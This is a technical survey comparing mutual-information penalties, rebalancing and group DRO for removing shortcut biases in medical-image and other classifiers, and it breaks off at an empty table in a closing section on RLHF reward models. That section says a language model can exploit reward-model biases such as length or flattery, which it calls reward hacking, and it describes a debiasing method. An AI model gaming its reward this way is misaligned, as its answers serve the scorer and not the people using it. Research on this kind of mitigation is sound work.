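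The retinal scans give the strongest evidence for using a penalty. MINE scored 7 points more than rebalancing, and distance correlation combined with rebalancing scored 8 points more. The standard error of these differences is about 4 points, almost entirely because the rebalanced networks varied so much. The penalties also gave steadier results, which would be useful to someone who can train only one network, even if the true average gain is smaller than measured.

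Gradient reversal did well on the digits and scans but was 20 points behind rebalancing on the X-rays. When Müller and Berens combined the two methods, the score was 12 points lower than with rebalancing alone. Poor optimisation is a more likely cause than the conflict between hiding the attribute and keeping the label, which can't explain the drop because rebalancing removes it.

However, this is not a clean test of MINE against a bias predictor, because MINE's estimator got many more updates per encoder update, probably hundreds on the X-rays, and the networks with gradient reversal had no separate part for storing the attribute. A bias predictor with as many updates and the same divided embedding might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

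Adding rebalancing to distance correlation improved the X-ray score by 36 points, which Müller and Berens emphasise as evidence that the two methods complement each other well. However, rebalancing alone reaches an accuracy of 84, so it accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gain. The distance correlation penalty mostly made the embedding cleaner.

### What stays in the embedding, and how long training takes

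Müller and Berens tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the attribute from Z₁, or from the whole embedding for gradient reversal, using balanced test data. The first three columns below give its accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. The other three give the training time until convergence, in minutes on a single GPU.

| Method | Stroke | Sex | Filter | Time, digits | Time, X-rays | Time, scans |
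|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 85 | 84 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient reversal | 59 | 69 | 76 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 55 | 61 | 65 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 52 | 54 | 55 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 48 | 52 | 53 | 501 | 52 | 76 |
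| MINE and rebalancing | 52 | 50 | 54 | 103 | 23 | 63 |

Rebalancing corrects the classifier without removing the biased attribute from the embedding. On the digits, stroke thickness could be recovered slightly more often from the rebalanced networks than from the ordinary ones (84% against 80%), yet the rebalanced networks had an AUROC of 97 on both the balanced and the inverted test sets. The label classifier had learned not to use the thickness, but nothing in the objective required the encoder to remove it, and the encoder had a reason to compute it because Z₂ has to predict the attribute. *BiasFlow* likewise notes that, for methods that use group labels, high accuracy on the worst group does not guarantee that the rest of the network has become invariant to the attribute.

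With MINE, a nearest-neighbour probe could barely recover the attribute on any of the three datasets, with or without rebalancing. Distance correlation did nearly as well, but only on rebalanced data. Such a probe works well on a two-number embedding but can easily miss information in a wide one, so these figures probably overstate the removal of the attribute less than they would for a wide embedding.

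MINE is slow because of the extra estimator updates. On the X-rays it took 26 times as long as rebalancing. On the digits it took more than eight hours, compared with about a minute for rebalancing. Testing a single value of λ on all five folds therefore takes nearly 42 hours, while rebalancing has no λ to test. Rebalancing the data first shortened MINE's training, to 103 minutes on the digits, but that is still 34 times as long as distance correlation took on the same data.

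### How strong the correlation has to be

Müller and Berens also varied the share of aligned images while keeping the inverted test set the same. For reference, this table shows how much information label and attribute share at several of these levels, and the effective sample size that remains after weighting all the groups equally:

| Aligned images | I(Y;B), bits | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
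| 70% | 0.12 | 84% |
| 85% | 0.39 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.86 | 8% |

On the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training up to 85%. At 95%, most gained 5 to 10 points of AUROC. At 98%, both MINE and rebalancing gained about 25 to 30 points, while distance correlation without rebalancing gained only about 10. Results on the retinal scans were similar, with gains beginning at around 90 to 93% and reaching 40 to 50 points at 98%.

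On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%, perhaps because fluid around the lungs is harder to recognise than the shape of a digit. MINE generally helped most there, followed by rebalancing and by distance correlation with rebalancing. Gradient reversal got worse above 90% unless the data were rebalanced.

Rebalancing remained among the best methods on the digits and the scans at 98%, even though it then depends on very few conflicting images. The benchmark does not include levels above 98%, where a penalty might have more of an advantage.

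Correlations this strong occur in practice. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source.

### The 2024 version of the benchmark

In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, an earlier study that shares its two lead authors with the 2026 one, MINE had a much clearer lead. The X-ray training set had 20,800 aligned images and 1,092 conflicting ones, and the network was a ResNet-50 instead of the later ResNet-18. The AUROC figures were:

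| Method | Held-out data like the training set | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5 | 80.5 | 45.8 |
| Rebalancing | not given | 90.0 | 79.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 95.5 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| Distance correlation | 98.3 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| MINE | 93.8 | 92.4 | 87.7 |

MINE beat rebalancing by 8 points on the inverted set in the 2024 study, but by only 1 point in the 2026 study. The 2024 study gives no spread between folds, and the two studies differ in network, batch size and training length, so it isn't clear why the lead shrank. The method of selecting networks in 2024 probably did not favour MINE. The team rebalanced the data before dividing it into folds, so it selected the rebalanced networks by their loss on balanced data and all the others, including MINE, by their loss on correlated data.

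The table also shows that the penalty lowers performance if the correlation persists in use. On data like the training set, MINE scored almost 5 points lower than ordinary training. Some loss is unavoidable because patient sex helps to predict the disease in that sample.

On the digits, MINE's accuracy was 94.2% on the inverted set but only 91.6% on the balanced one. This gap seems more likely to come from easier-to-classify groups dominating the inverted set than from overcorrection. An overcorrected embedding would still reveal stroke thickness on balanced data, but the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted it with only 48.9% accuracy.

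Both studies have the same main limits. The embedding has only four numbers, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has 512, and mutual information is far easier to estimate in two dimensions than in hundreds. Both studies consider only one attribute at a time, with two values. The 2026 ResNet-18 was not pretrained on other images, and pretraining might have given it better features to fall back on. Neither study included group DRO or last-layer retraining.

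### Hair colour in celebrity photographs

An older comparison by Zhu and colleagues does include group DRO. They tested their cross-sample penalty on CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. On conflicting examples, such as blond men, their method scored 87.5%, while their table gives 81.2% for group DRO.

That figure seems to be a copying error. Zhu and colleagues did not run group DRO themselves, and their baseline numbers match those of Nam and colleagues, except that two rows are swapped. Nam and colleagues' table gives 83.4% for group DRO and 81.2% for the *Learning from Failure* method. The correct lead for hair colour is therefore about 4 points. For the other task, recognising heavy makeup, the rows are in the right order, and the penalty scores 53.4% against 50.2% for group DRO.

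Even those 4 points are doubtful, because other researchers got better results from group DRO on the same task. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) reports 87.9% for group DRO, apparently in worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on the conflicting examples can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, so group DRO would at least match the penalty on those examples. But Seo and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of only 77.6% for group DRO. The three runs of group DRO therefore differ by more than the penalty's supposed lead.

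Shrestha and colleagues avoided this problem by running every method themselves, with the same ResNet-18 and the same search procedure. They first tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then each method's own settings, and selected by validation accuracy with all groups counted equally. The only mutual-information penalty among the methods was Kim and colleagues' *Learning Not to Learn*. Accuracy on CelebA, averaged over the four groups, was:

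| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 79.2 |
| Weighting the groups equally | 87.4 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 |

The penalty didn't help, while simple weighting gained 7 points. Spectral decoupling, which only discourages large outputs and doesn't use the attribute labels, did as well as group DRO. These are single runs that test only one penalty, from 2018, so a better estimator might have helped. Seo and colleagues' conditional penalty did help on this task, but its worst-group accuracy was 10 points below their own result for group DRO.

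Reweighting should do better on these photographs because the difficulty lies more in the rarity of blond hair, and of blond men above all, than in a strong link between hair colour and gender. Non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, and blond men make up only 0.86% of the training set, with roughly 50 non-blond men for every blond one. These proportions imply that hair colour and gender share only about 0.09 bits of information, compared with 0.71 bits in the X-ray benchmark. A network that ignored gender would still have seen far more non-blond people and would tend to answer "not blond" in doubtful cases. Weighting the groups equally corrects both the shortage of blond examples and the link with gender, while the penalty addresses only the link. Seo and colleagues also got their best result by combining the penalty with group DRO.

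Reweighting has problems besides the sensitivity to validation data described earlier. In the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, it improved results on blond hair but worsened them on other hair colours. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing classes or groups, by subsampling or reweighting, was as accurate on the worst group as the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Group labels were most useful for choosing between trained networks, and less useful during training. If so, part of the advantage of any method that uses attribute labels may come from selecting on balanced data, which would help ordinary training too.

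Later work has not established which method is best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that independent benchmarks often give mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the leading methods.

### Other dependence penalties against group DRO

Kavak and colleagues recently compared their conditional distance correlation, several other dependence penalties and adversarial training with group DRO, but did not include MINE or plain rebalancing. They used six datasets, with the same network for all methods on each dataset, and could run group DRO on only three of them. They selected the settings on unbiased validation data for all but the language task. In the table, CIRCE is a penalty that extends a conditional version of HSIC. The first two columns give accuracy on balanced data and the third gives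 worst-group accuracy, all in per cent.

| Method | Birds, with background as the attribute | Sex, with skin tone as the attribute | Sentence pairs, with negation as the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.0 | 74.4 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial training | 84.5 | 84.6 | 35.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.5 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Conditional distance correlation | 87.4 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| CIRCE | 89.4 | 82.2 | 51.6 |
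| Ordinary training on unbiased data | 90.8 | 90.4 | – |

Conditional distance correlation beat group DRO each time, but only by 0.5 to 1 point, about the same as the spread between runs. CIRCE did best on the birds, possibly because it was tuned over 125 combinations of settings, compared with 36 each for distance correlation and adversarial training. On the sentence pairs, CIRCE did worse than training with no penalty.

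Adversarial training performed similarly to group DRO on both image datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy by 26 points on the sentence pairs. It acts as an unconditional penalty, and Veitch and colleagues had also found that such a penalty didn't help on sentence pairs of this kind. But the images have the same conflict between label and attribute, so unstable training may also have contributed to the drop.

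The remaining three datasets have continuous attributes, and two also have continuous labels, so group DRO cannot be run because there are no groups. In one dataset, the task was to recognise the pose of a face, and the attribute was the direction of the light. Conditional distance correlation raised accuracy from 60.7% to 77.0% on this task, compared with 69.2% for adversarial training.

These penalties also show that MINE's long training times are not typical. With batches of 1,024 face images, one pass through the data took 29.1 seconds with conditional distance correlation and 29.4 seconds with group DRO. The extra work is mainly in finding a good λ and kernel width.

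### When the penalty earns its cost over rebalancing

If every group has some examples and only the predictions matter, rebalancing should come first. On the X-rays, it took two minutes and gave nearly all of the improvement. On the celebrity photographs, where the rare group was the main difficulty, it did far better than the only mutual-information penalty tested there. Because tuning affects all these methods so much, scarce attribute labels are probably better used for a balanced validation set than for a more complex training objective.

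A penalty is worth adding when the embedding has to be free of the attribute, for example because other people will train new classifiers on it. After rebalancing, patient sex could still be read from the embedding 67% of the time, and last-layer retraining doesn't change the embedding. A penalty may also be worth trying when rebalanced networks vary a lot from run to run, as they did on the retinal scans. In both cases, distance correlation on rebalanced data gave about the same results as MINE, and on the X-rays it took 3 minutes instead of 52.

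MINE therefore has a narrower role. In the 2026 benchmark, it was the only penalty that worked well on all three datasets without rebalancing, so it is a reasonable choice when rebalancing is impractical, such as when the attribute has too many values to form groups. If rebalancing is impractical because the conflicting groups are empty, collecting even a few dozen conflicting examples is likely to be more useful than spending hours on estimator updates, because without those examples nobody can check whether the penalty has worked.

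## Which kinds of bias does the method suit?

Colour in handwritten digits is close to an ideal case for the mutual-information penalty. A program can read the colour from the pixels, the shape of a digit does not depend on it, and the data contain no other bias. Most biases outside such experiments lack at least one of these properties. Müller and Berens generally found little benefit from any method unless the correlation was strong, but a strong correlation does not make up for a missing property.

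### Where the attribute labels come from

For the coloured digits, Ragonesi and colleagues used each image's maximum pixel value as its colour label, which works because the background is black. Such labels take almost no effort to produce and contain no human errors. Other attributes have no labels. Chest X-rays, for example, show hospital tags, strips and medical devices that may correlate with the diagnosis. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, lists these as unlabelled attributes in a large public collection.

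Existing labels can also be wrong. Suppose a random 10% of the colour labels in the two-colour example are incorrect. An embedding that records only the colour then shares 0.531 bits with the noisy labels instead of 1 bit, and an embedding that records only the digit's label shares 0.416 bits instead of 0.714. The difference between them, which steers the network away from colour, falls by 60%, from 0.286 to 0.115 bits. The label-only embedding still has the lower penalty, but errors in the estimate can more easily outweigh the smaller difference.

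Noisy labels also make rebalancing less effective. With these labels, 14% of the images appear to conflict, but two-thirds of those are aligned images with the wrong colour label. If we weight the four apparent groups equally, only 16% of the weighted data really conflict, so colour still predicts the label 84% of the time.

Annotation errors that depend on the target label do more damage than random ones. If annotators guess the attribute from the label, for example by assuming that every nurse is a woman, the two become identical in the annotations, and neither form of the penalty can separate them.

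When most attribute labels are missing, they can be inferred, as *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) does using a small labelled set. Inferred labels that are 90% accurate, with random errors, would weaken the penalty as just calculated. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) reports that its more careful inference competes with true group labels on some datasets, but not all.

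*Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) avoids the need for attribute labels by reducing the variation among text embeddings within each class. If every example of a class had the same embedding, I(Z;B|Y) would be zero for any attribute, even one that nobody had identified. On two text datasets, probes recovered less information about protected attributes after this training than after methods that used attribute labels. But an embedding that holds little beyond the class label would be of little use for other tasks.

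### Whether the attribute and the task share evidence

The penalty raised accuracy far more on coloured digits than on faces, where the same features may indicate both age and gender. A useful test is whether someone could change the attribute in an image without altering any evidence for the label. This is easy for a digit's colour. But Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that changing a patient's sex in a chest X-ray might affect the torso, the organs, the distribution of tissue and the appearance of the disease. It is unclear which of these should stay fixed.

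In such cases, even the conditional penalty can remove useful evidence. Suppose that 80% of sick men have a severe form of a disease and 80% of sick women a mild one, with equal numbers of sick men and women. Among the sick, severity and sex then have 0.28 bits of mutual information, so an embedding that records severity cannot be independent of sex given the diagnosis. To reduce the penalty to zero, the network would have to give some mild and some severe cases the same embedding, and therefore the same predicted risk. Petersen and colleagues also mention tissue that obscures the image more in one group than in another. The network should then be less confident about that group, which strict invariance does not allow.

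### Categories, numbers and bins

MINE is easier to train on discrete attributes, which is a reason to bin a continuous attribute such as age. But by the data-processing inequality, binning can only lower the mutual information, so the penalty can be zero while the embedding still reveals the attribute. Suppose all ages from 20 to 79 are equally common, and the bins are "under 50" and "50 or over". An embedding that records only how many years (0 to 29) a patient's age is above the bottom of its bin has no mutual information with the bins. Yet it narrows the age down to two values, providing 4.9 of the 5.9 bits needed to identify it.

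When age is divided into bins, the penalty doesn't apply to differences within a bin, so the network is more likely to keep a rough estimate of age there. If ages are evenly spread, k equal bins leave 1/k² of the variance in age inside the bins. Two bins leave 25% and twelve five-year bins leave 0.7%. However, more bins mean fewer examples in each and a noisier estimate of mutual information. The usual coding, with a separate yes-or-no entry for each bin, also ignores the order of the ages. If 29 and 30 fall in different bins, it treats them as being as different as 29 and 79.

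*From Discrete to Continuous* (2024) compares binned and unbinned attributes for clustering records independently of a sensitive attribute. On census data, its method without bins left a dependence score of 0.4, against 4.8 for the better of two earlier methods that used bins. On crime data, the scores were 10.5 and 33.7. The methods also differ in other ways, so binning may not explain the whole gap. Poorly chosen bins can also magnify bias in later analyses, according to *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025), which proposes boundaries that give every bin the same mix of demographic groups.

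For a continuous attribute, distance correlation or HSIC on the raw values is therefore a sensible first choice. If training requires bins, the final probe should still predict the raw value.

### Several biases at once

Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. The following table assumes a two-valued label and two-valued attributes that are each 95% aligned, equally balanced overall and independent of one another given the label:

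| Attributes | Groups | Images that conflict on every attribute | Effective sample size after equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 0.7% |

With three attributes, only seven or eight of 60,000 images would conflict on all three. A digit dataset that Shrestha and colleagues built has ten labels and seven attributes with ten values each, which makes 100 million possible groups.

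In the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, *Learning Not to Learn* scored lower than ordinary training on the digits, even with all seven attributes labelled. On questions about photographs, where the attribute divided the data into 133,328 groups, it scored 10.7% against 44.8% for ordinary training. It did badly on both even though the unconditional penalty doesn't need examples of every group, which should be an advantage here. Group DRO and reweighting also did badly.

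Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, designed a MINE penalty for several attributes. The encoder's output has one part for the label (Z₁) and an equally large part for each attribute (together Z₂). One classifier predicts the label from Z₁. Another predicts all the attributes from Z₂, after learned weights have scaled each attribute's part. A single MINE network estimates the mutual information between Z₁ and the whole of Z₂, so extra attributes add little computation. The loss is

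γ₀L₀ + Σ γᵢLᵢ + λ I(Z₁;Z₂)

where L₀ is the loss for the label and Lᵢ the loss for attribute i. Each γ is the ratio of that loss to the average loss, raised to a power, so the method gives more weight to whatever the network currently predicts worst. MINE receives four or five updates for each update of the main network in the first two experiments.

A joint estimate can also detect information that separate estimates miss. For example, an embedding that records only whether two unrelated, evenly split attributes match holds 1 bit of information about the pair but none about either attribute alone.

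The three experiments were:

- **Brain scans.** The network predicted whether a person was under 51 or over 57 from one slice of an MRI scan, after training on 2,896 slices. The attributes were sex and which of two national studies the scan came from. For each age group, 90% of the slices came from a specific sex and study.
- **X-rays with two attributes.** The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with 4,126 training images. The attributes were sex and age (under 50 or over 60), with the same 90% correlation.
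- **X-rays with three attributes.** The task was the same, with 9,850 training images. The attributes were sex, age and the presence of other lung diseases, but Fay and colleagues induced a correlation only for sex and left the other two at their natural distributions.

Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on data like the training set, on inverted data and on balanced data, in that order. "One attribute at a time" is the average accuracy of separate networks, each with a MINE penalty against a single attribute.

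| Method | Brain scans | X-rays, two attributes | X-rays, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3 / 27.2 / 70.2 | 82.6 / 42.6 / 64.0 | 85.4 / 57.4 / 71.5 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 / 81.9 / 87.3 | 77.7 / 70.3 / 76.4 | 74.2 / 69.4 / 71.4 |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 / 41.7 / 73.4 | 87.8 / 42.2 / 69.0 | 87.0 / 54.9 / 70.9 |
| One attribute at a time | 74.4 / 45.7 / 58.9 | 87.2 / 51.0 / 71.4 | – |
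| MIMM-X | 84.2 / 82.8 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 81.7 / 70.2 / 72.9 |

MIMM-X scored highest on all three inverted sets, but it led rebalancing by only 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 points, each less than the sampling error for test sets of this size. On balanced brain scans, rebalancing scored 4.7 points higher, well outside that error. Both methods scored far higher than distance correlation, which Müller and Berens also found weak on X-rays without rebalancing.

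The label part of MIMM-X's embedding contained little information about the attributes. In the experiment with three attributes, a classifier could predict sex, age and other lung diseases from it with 52.6%, 53.1% and 50.9% accuracy, compared with 66.6%, 60.9% and 60.3% without a penalty. Rebalancing brought the accuracy about as close to chance. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the number of training images for the brain scans. But weighting the losses would avoid repeating images, and MIMM-X also needs extra computation for its estimator updates.

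The penalty can fail without the loss scaling and the attribute weights. In their tests without both, accuracy on brain scans was close to chance on all three test sets. They explain that the attributes are easier to learn and can dominate the training signal. The penalty weight of 1.5 may also have been too high, since the exact objective is only guaranteed to preserve the label up to a weight of 1. When the network already predicts both attributes almost perfectly, the scaling multiplies the label loss by about 3^0.3 = 1.39, which lowers the penalty's relative weight to about 1.1.

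With the attribute weights but no loss scaling, accuracy was 94.2% on data like the training set and 33.2% on inverted data. Z₂, the attribute part of the embedding, predicted sex and study barely better than chance. The bias had stayed in Z₁, where it was not penalised, so anyone using this indirect penalty should check that Z₂ still predicts the attributes.

Other recent methods handle several known biases without using mutual information. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025), for example, first trains the network with labelled bias features and then fine-tunes it to be insensitive to the remaining bias directions.

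### Shortcuts that nobody named

All these methods depend on a complete list of biases. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They pasted pictures of cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and added an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

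With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 14.6 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.3 points when only the object was. Group DRO with background labels reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds to 4.2 points but increased the drop for unusual objects to 26.9. When Li and colleagues balanced the groups by subsampling with only the object labels, the drop for unusual backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Group DRO with both sets of labels reduced both drops.

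They did not test a mutual-information penalty, but it could have the same effect. If the penalty discourages the network from encoding the background, the object still predicts the label 95% of the time. Fay and colleagues' networks performed poorly when penalised for one attribute at a time, which fits this explanation.

Inferring the missing labels from the network's early mistakes did not solve the problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, but after two passes both figures were about 71%. Labels inferred at either point mainly identify one of the shortcuts. Adding a shortcut doesn't always reduce performance, though. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with both background and watermark shortcuts performed better than networks trained with one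 of them alone and worse than networks trained with the other.

Medical data can contain many such shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks as was common early in the pandemic, with all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. They had used the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions accordingly.

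Penalising information about the side markers would have left the other cues available to the network. Penalising information about the source would cover them all, but here source and diagnosis match exactly, so it would also penalise information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues make the same objection to domain adaptation. They also warn that tests at another hospital can miss a shortcut, because some cues, such as patient positioning, still predict the diagnosis there. Later, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast also predicted the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

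Searching for biases before choosing a penalty is therefore worthwhile. *ShortKit-ML* provides several kinds of test for shortcuts in medical-image embeddings. *BiasEdit* (2026) identifies candidate attributes automatically, partly by their mutual information with the label, and then edits images to create conflicting examples. This works even when the training set contains no such examples, the case in which the penalty's objective fails.

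Penalising mutual information can also help separate features when no biased attribute is named. *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) splits patient records into "causal" and "biased" features and penalises the mutual information between them. The penalty raised the AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care by 1.6 to 1.7 points. But the final classifier receives both sets of features, and the tests did not reverse a known correlation, so the gain is not evidence that the network stopped using a bias.

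### Robustness or fairness

If the aim is robustness, the penalty has failed unless accuracy improves on data without the correlation. If the aim is fairness, removing the attribute may be worthwhile even at some cost in accuracy. Ragonesi and colleagues' German credit experiment is an example, and they compared its results with published ones for other methods. The gap is the difference in true-positive rates between younger and older customers, in percentage points:

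| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a simpler classifier | 74 ± 3 | 10 ± 6 |
| The same kind of classifier, optimised for a small gap | 73 ± 4 | 5 ± 3 |
| Neural network | 74 ± 4 | 47 ± 19 |
| Neural network with another fairness penalty | 73 ± 3 | 25 ± 14 |
| Mutual-information penalty, λ = 1 | 72 ± 3 | 5 ± 5 |

The two-point loss in accuracy is within the variation between runs. The improvement in fairness is large compared with the ordinary neural network, but smaller compared with the support vector machine, which had a gap of only 10 points without any fairness method.

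The penalty does not target this gap directly. At zero mutual information, the network would approve the same share of younger and older customers, whether or not they were equally likely to repay. The conditional penalty would equalise true-positive rates. Petersen and colleagues add that developers can enforce equal error rates on the predictions, which restricts the network far less than requiring an invariant embedding. An invariant embedding may require the network to treat similar people from different groups differently so that the groups' distributions match.

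### Attributes that really affect the label

Some attributes should inform the prediction, such as a patient's age, because many diseases become more common with age. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. A classifier whose predictions are independent of age will have error rates in the two groups that sum to at least 20%, even if the images would allow a perfect diagnosis.

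The conditional penalty permits a perfect diagnosis, but it still makes predictions less accurate when the images are ambiguous. For example, a finding may be three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, at any age. The probability of disease given this finding is then 25% for a younger patient and 56% for an older one, but a network that cannot use age would give 43% for both. Since the embedding is independent of age given the disease, a doctor could account for age afterwards by multiplying the odds of disease in the patient's age group by three. The same calculation can adjust for how common the disease is at a particular hospital.

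Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off on chest X-rays in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, with a second output that predicted age in years. They varied how much age information the embedding held by scaling this output's gradient up or down, or reversing it. Less age information made error rates slightly more equal across ages, but lowered overall performance.

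They then changed the training data. When patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, unfairness depended strongly on how much age information the networks encoded, and gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced performance. When they balanced the ages instead, the networks were fairer than those trained on the original data and performed just as well (an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.882). Among networks that encoded age about equally well, the average disparity in performance was 1.6% per decade of age with the balanced data and 47% with the biased data. The amount of age information in an embedding is therefore a poor predictor of how unfair the network will be.

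A large real difference in age doesn't always lead to a shortcut either. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and the network detected acne less reliably in older people. But varying the age information had no systematic effect on this difference in reliability, so removing that information would probably not have helped. By contrast, when the label was an enlarged heart and the attribute was race, some networks were fairer than the original and equally accurate. Training networks at several penalty weights and plotting fairness against performance can show whether removing the attribute information helps.

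### Choosing by the properties of the bias

| Property | The penalty suits | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | Recorded or computed, with few errors | Label a small balanced set by hand and use it for selection or last-layer retraining |
| Evidence for the label | Unchanged when the attribute changes | Balance the data first, and keep any penalty mild |
| Type of attribute | A few discrete values | Use distance correlation or HSIC on the raw values, with balanced data if possible |
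| Number of biases | One or a few, all named | Penalise them jointly, and search for others |
| Conflicting examples | Some for every attribute | Collect or create them |
| Aim | Robustness, or an embedding free of the attribute | For fair decisions alone, constrain the predictions |
| Effect on the label | None that should count | Keep the attribute, or use the conditional penalty and add its effect afterwards |

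## Does it work on biases in the reward models that train language models?

Developers often train language models to give answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so they first train a **reward model**, a network that predicts people's preferences. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one response and rejected the other. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

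P(first preferred) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The reward model is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, and the training loss is the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score the reward model gives a response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself. It can also learn to favour flattery, bold text or lists. Such biases do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because the language model can exploit them in every answer (known as reward hacking), for example by padding.

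The correlation between a bias and the preference labels can be weak. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test data in which the chosen response was longer in 58% of the pairs. Knowing which response is longer therefore gives only about 0.02 bits of information about which was chosen, compared with 0.714 bits in the two-colour example. Removing a bias this weak need not remove much label information.

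### A CLUB penalty on pairs of responses

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, apply the mutual-information penalty to reward models. Their method, DIR, uses CLUB, which Cheng had co-developed. For length, one training step works as follows:

1. Compute the reward model's last hidden state for each response, and subtract the rejected response's from the chosen one's. The difference Δh serves as the embedding.
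2. Set the attribute b to 1 if the chosen response is longer, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Train a two-layer bias predictor to guess b from Δh, with the reward model held fixed.
4. Update the reward model to lower the preference loss plus λ times the CLUB estimate of I(Δh;b), with the bias predictor held fixed.

The reward model was Llama 3.1 8B, and λ was 1. The bias predictor's initial learning rate was 500 times the reward model's, which should help it keep up. Training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 without the penalty, a far smaller slowdown than MINE's in the medical benchmarks. *GUARD* (2025) has a similar aim but uses adversarial training to reduce the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories.

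Li and colleagues derive their penalty from an unconditional objective, but in practice it is conditional, because Δh is always the chosen response minus the rejected one and so every pair has the same label. The penalty is therefore equivalent to I(Z;B|Y) for pairs in random order. If Δh is independent of b and the score is a linear function of the hidden state, the reward model will be equally accurate whether the chosen response is longer or shorter.

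Both the formula for the debiasing loss and the algorithm put a minus sign in front of the CLUB estimate. Minimising the loss as printed would increase the estimated information about length. The sign is probably a misprint, because Li and colleagues state the opposite aim and the biases they measured fell. A new implementation should add the CLUB estimate with a plus sign.

### How much the preference for length fell

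Li and colleagues trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and measured the correlation between reward and response length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. The correlation was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the five reward models tested. In a linear fit, length still accounted for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%.

The measure is also a poor match for the penalty. The preference loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. The correlation pools all the prompts, so it partly reflects these arbitrary constants. A correlation among responses to the same prompt would be more informative.

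A stronger penalty had a much larger effect. RM-Bench pairs are "easy" when the better response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" when it has the plainer one. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. Total accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 70.2%, and accuracy on another test set, RewardBench, fell considerably. *DIR Llama-3.1-8B Reward Model*, a reproduction by SilverStRock, reached a total of about 68.5% at λ = 1, slightly below the published 69.4%.

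### What the language model learned

Li and colleagues then used several reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts. The table shows its average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, the same average without the trivia test TriviaQA, and the mean length of its answers on a separate set of difficult prompts.

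| Reward model | Nine tests (%) | Without TriviaQA (%) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
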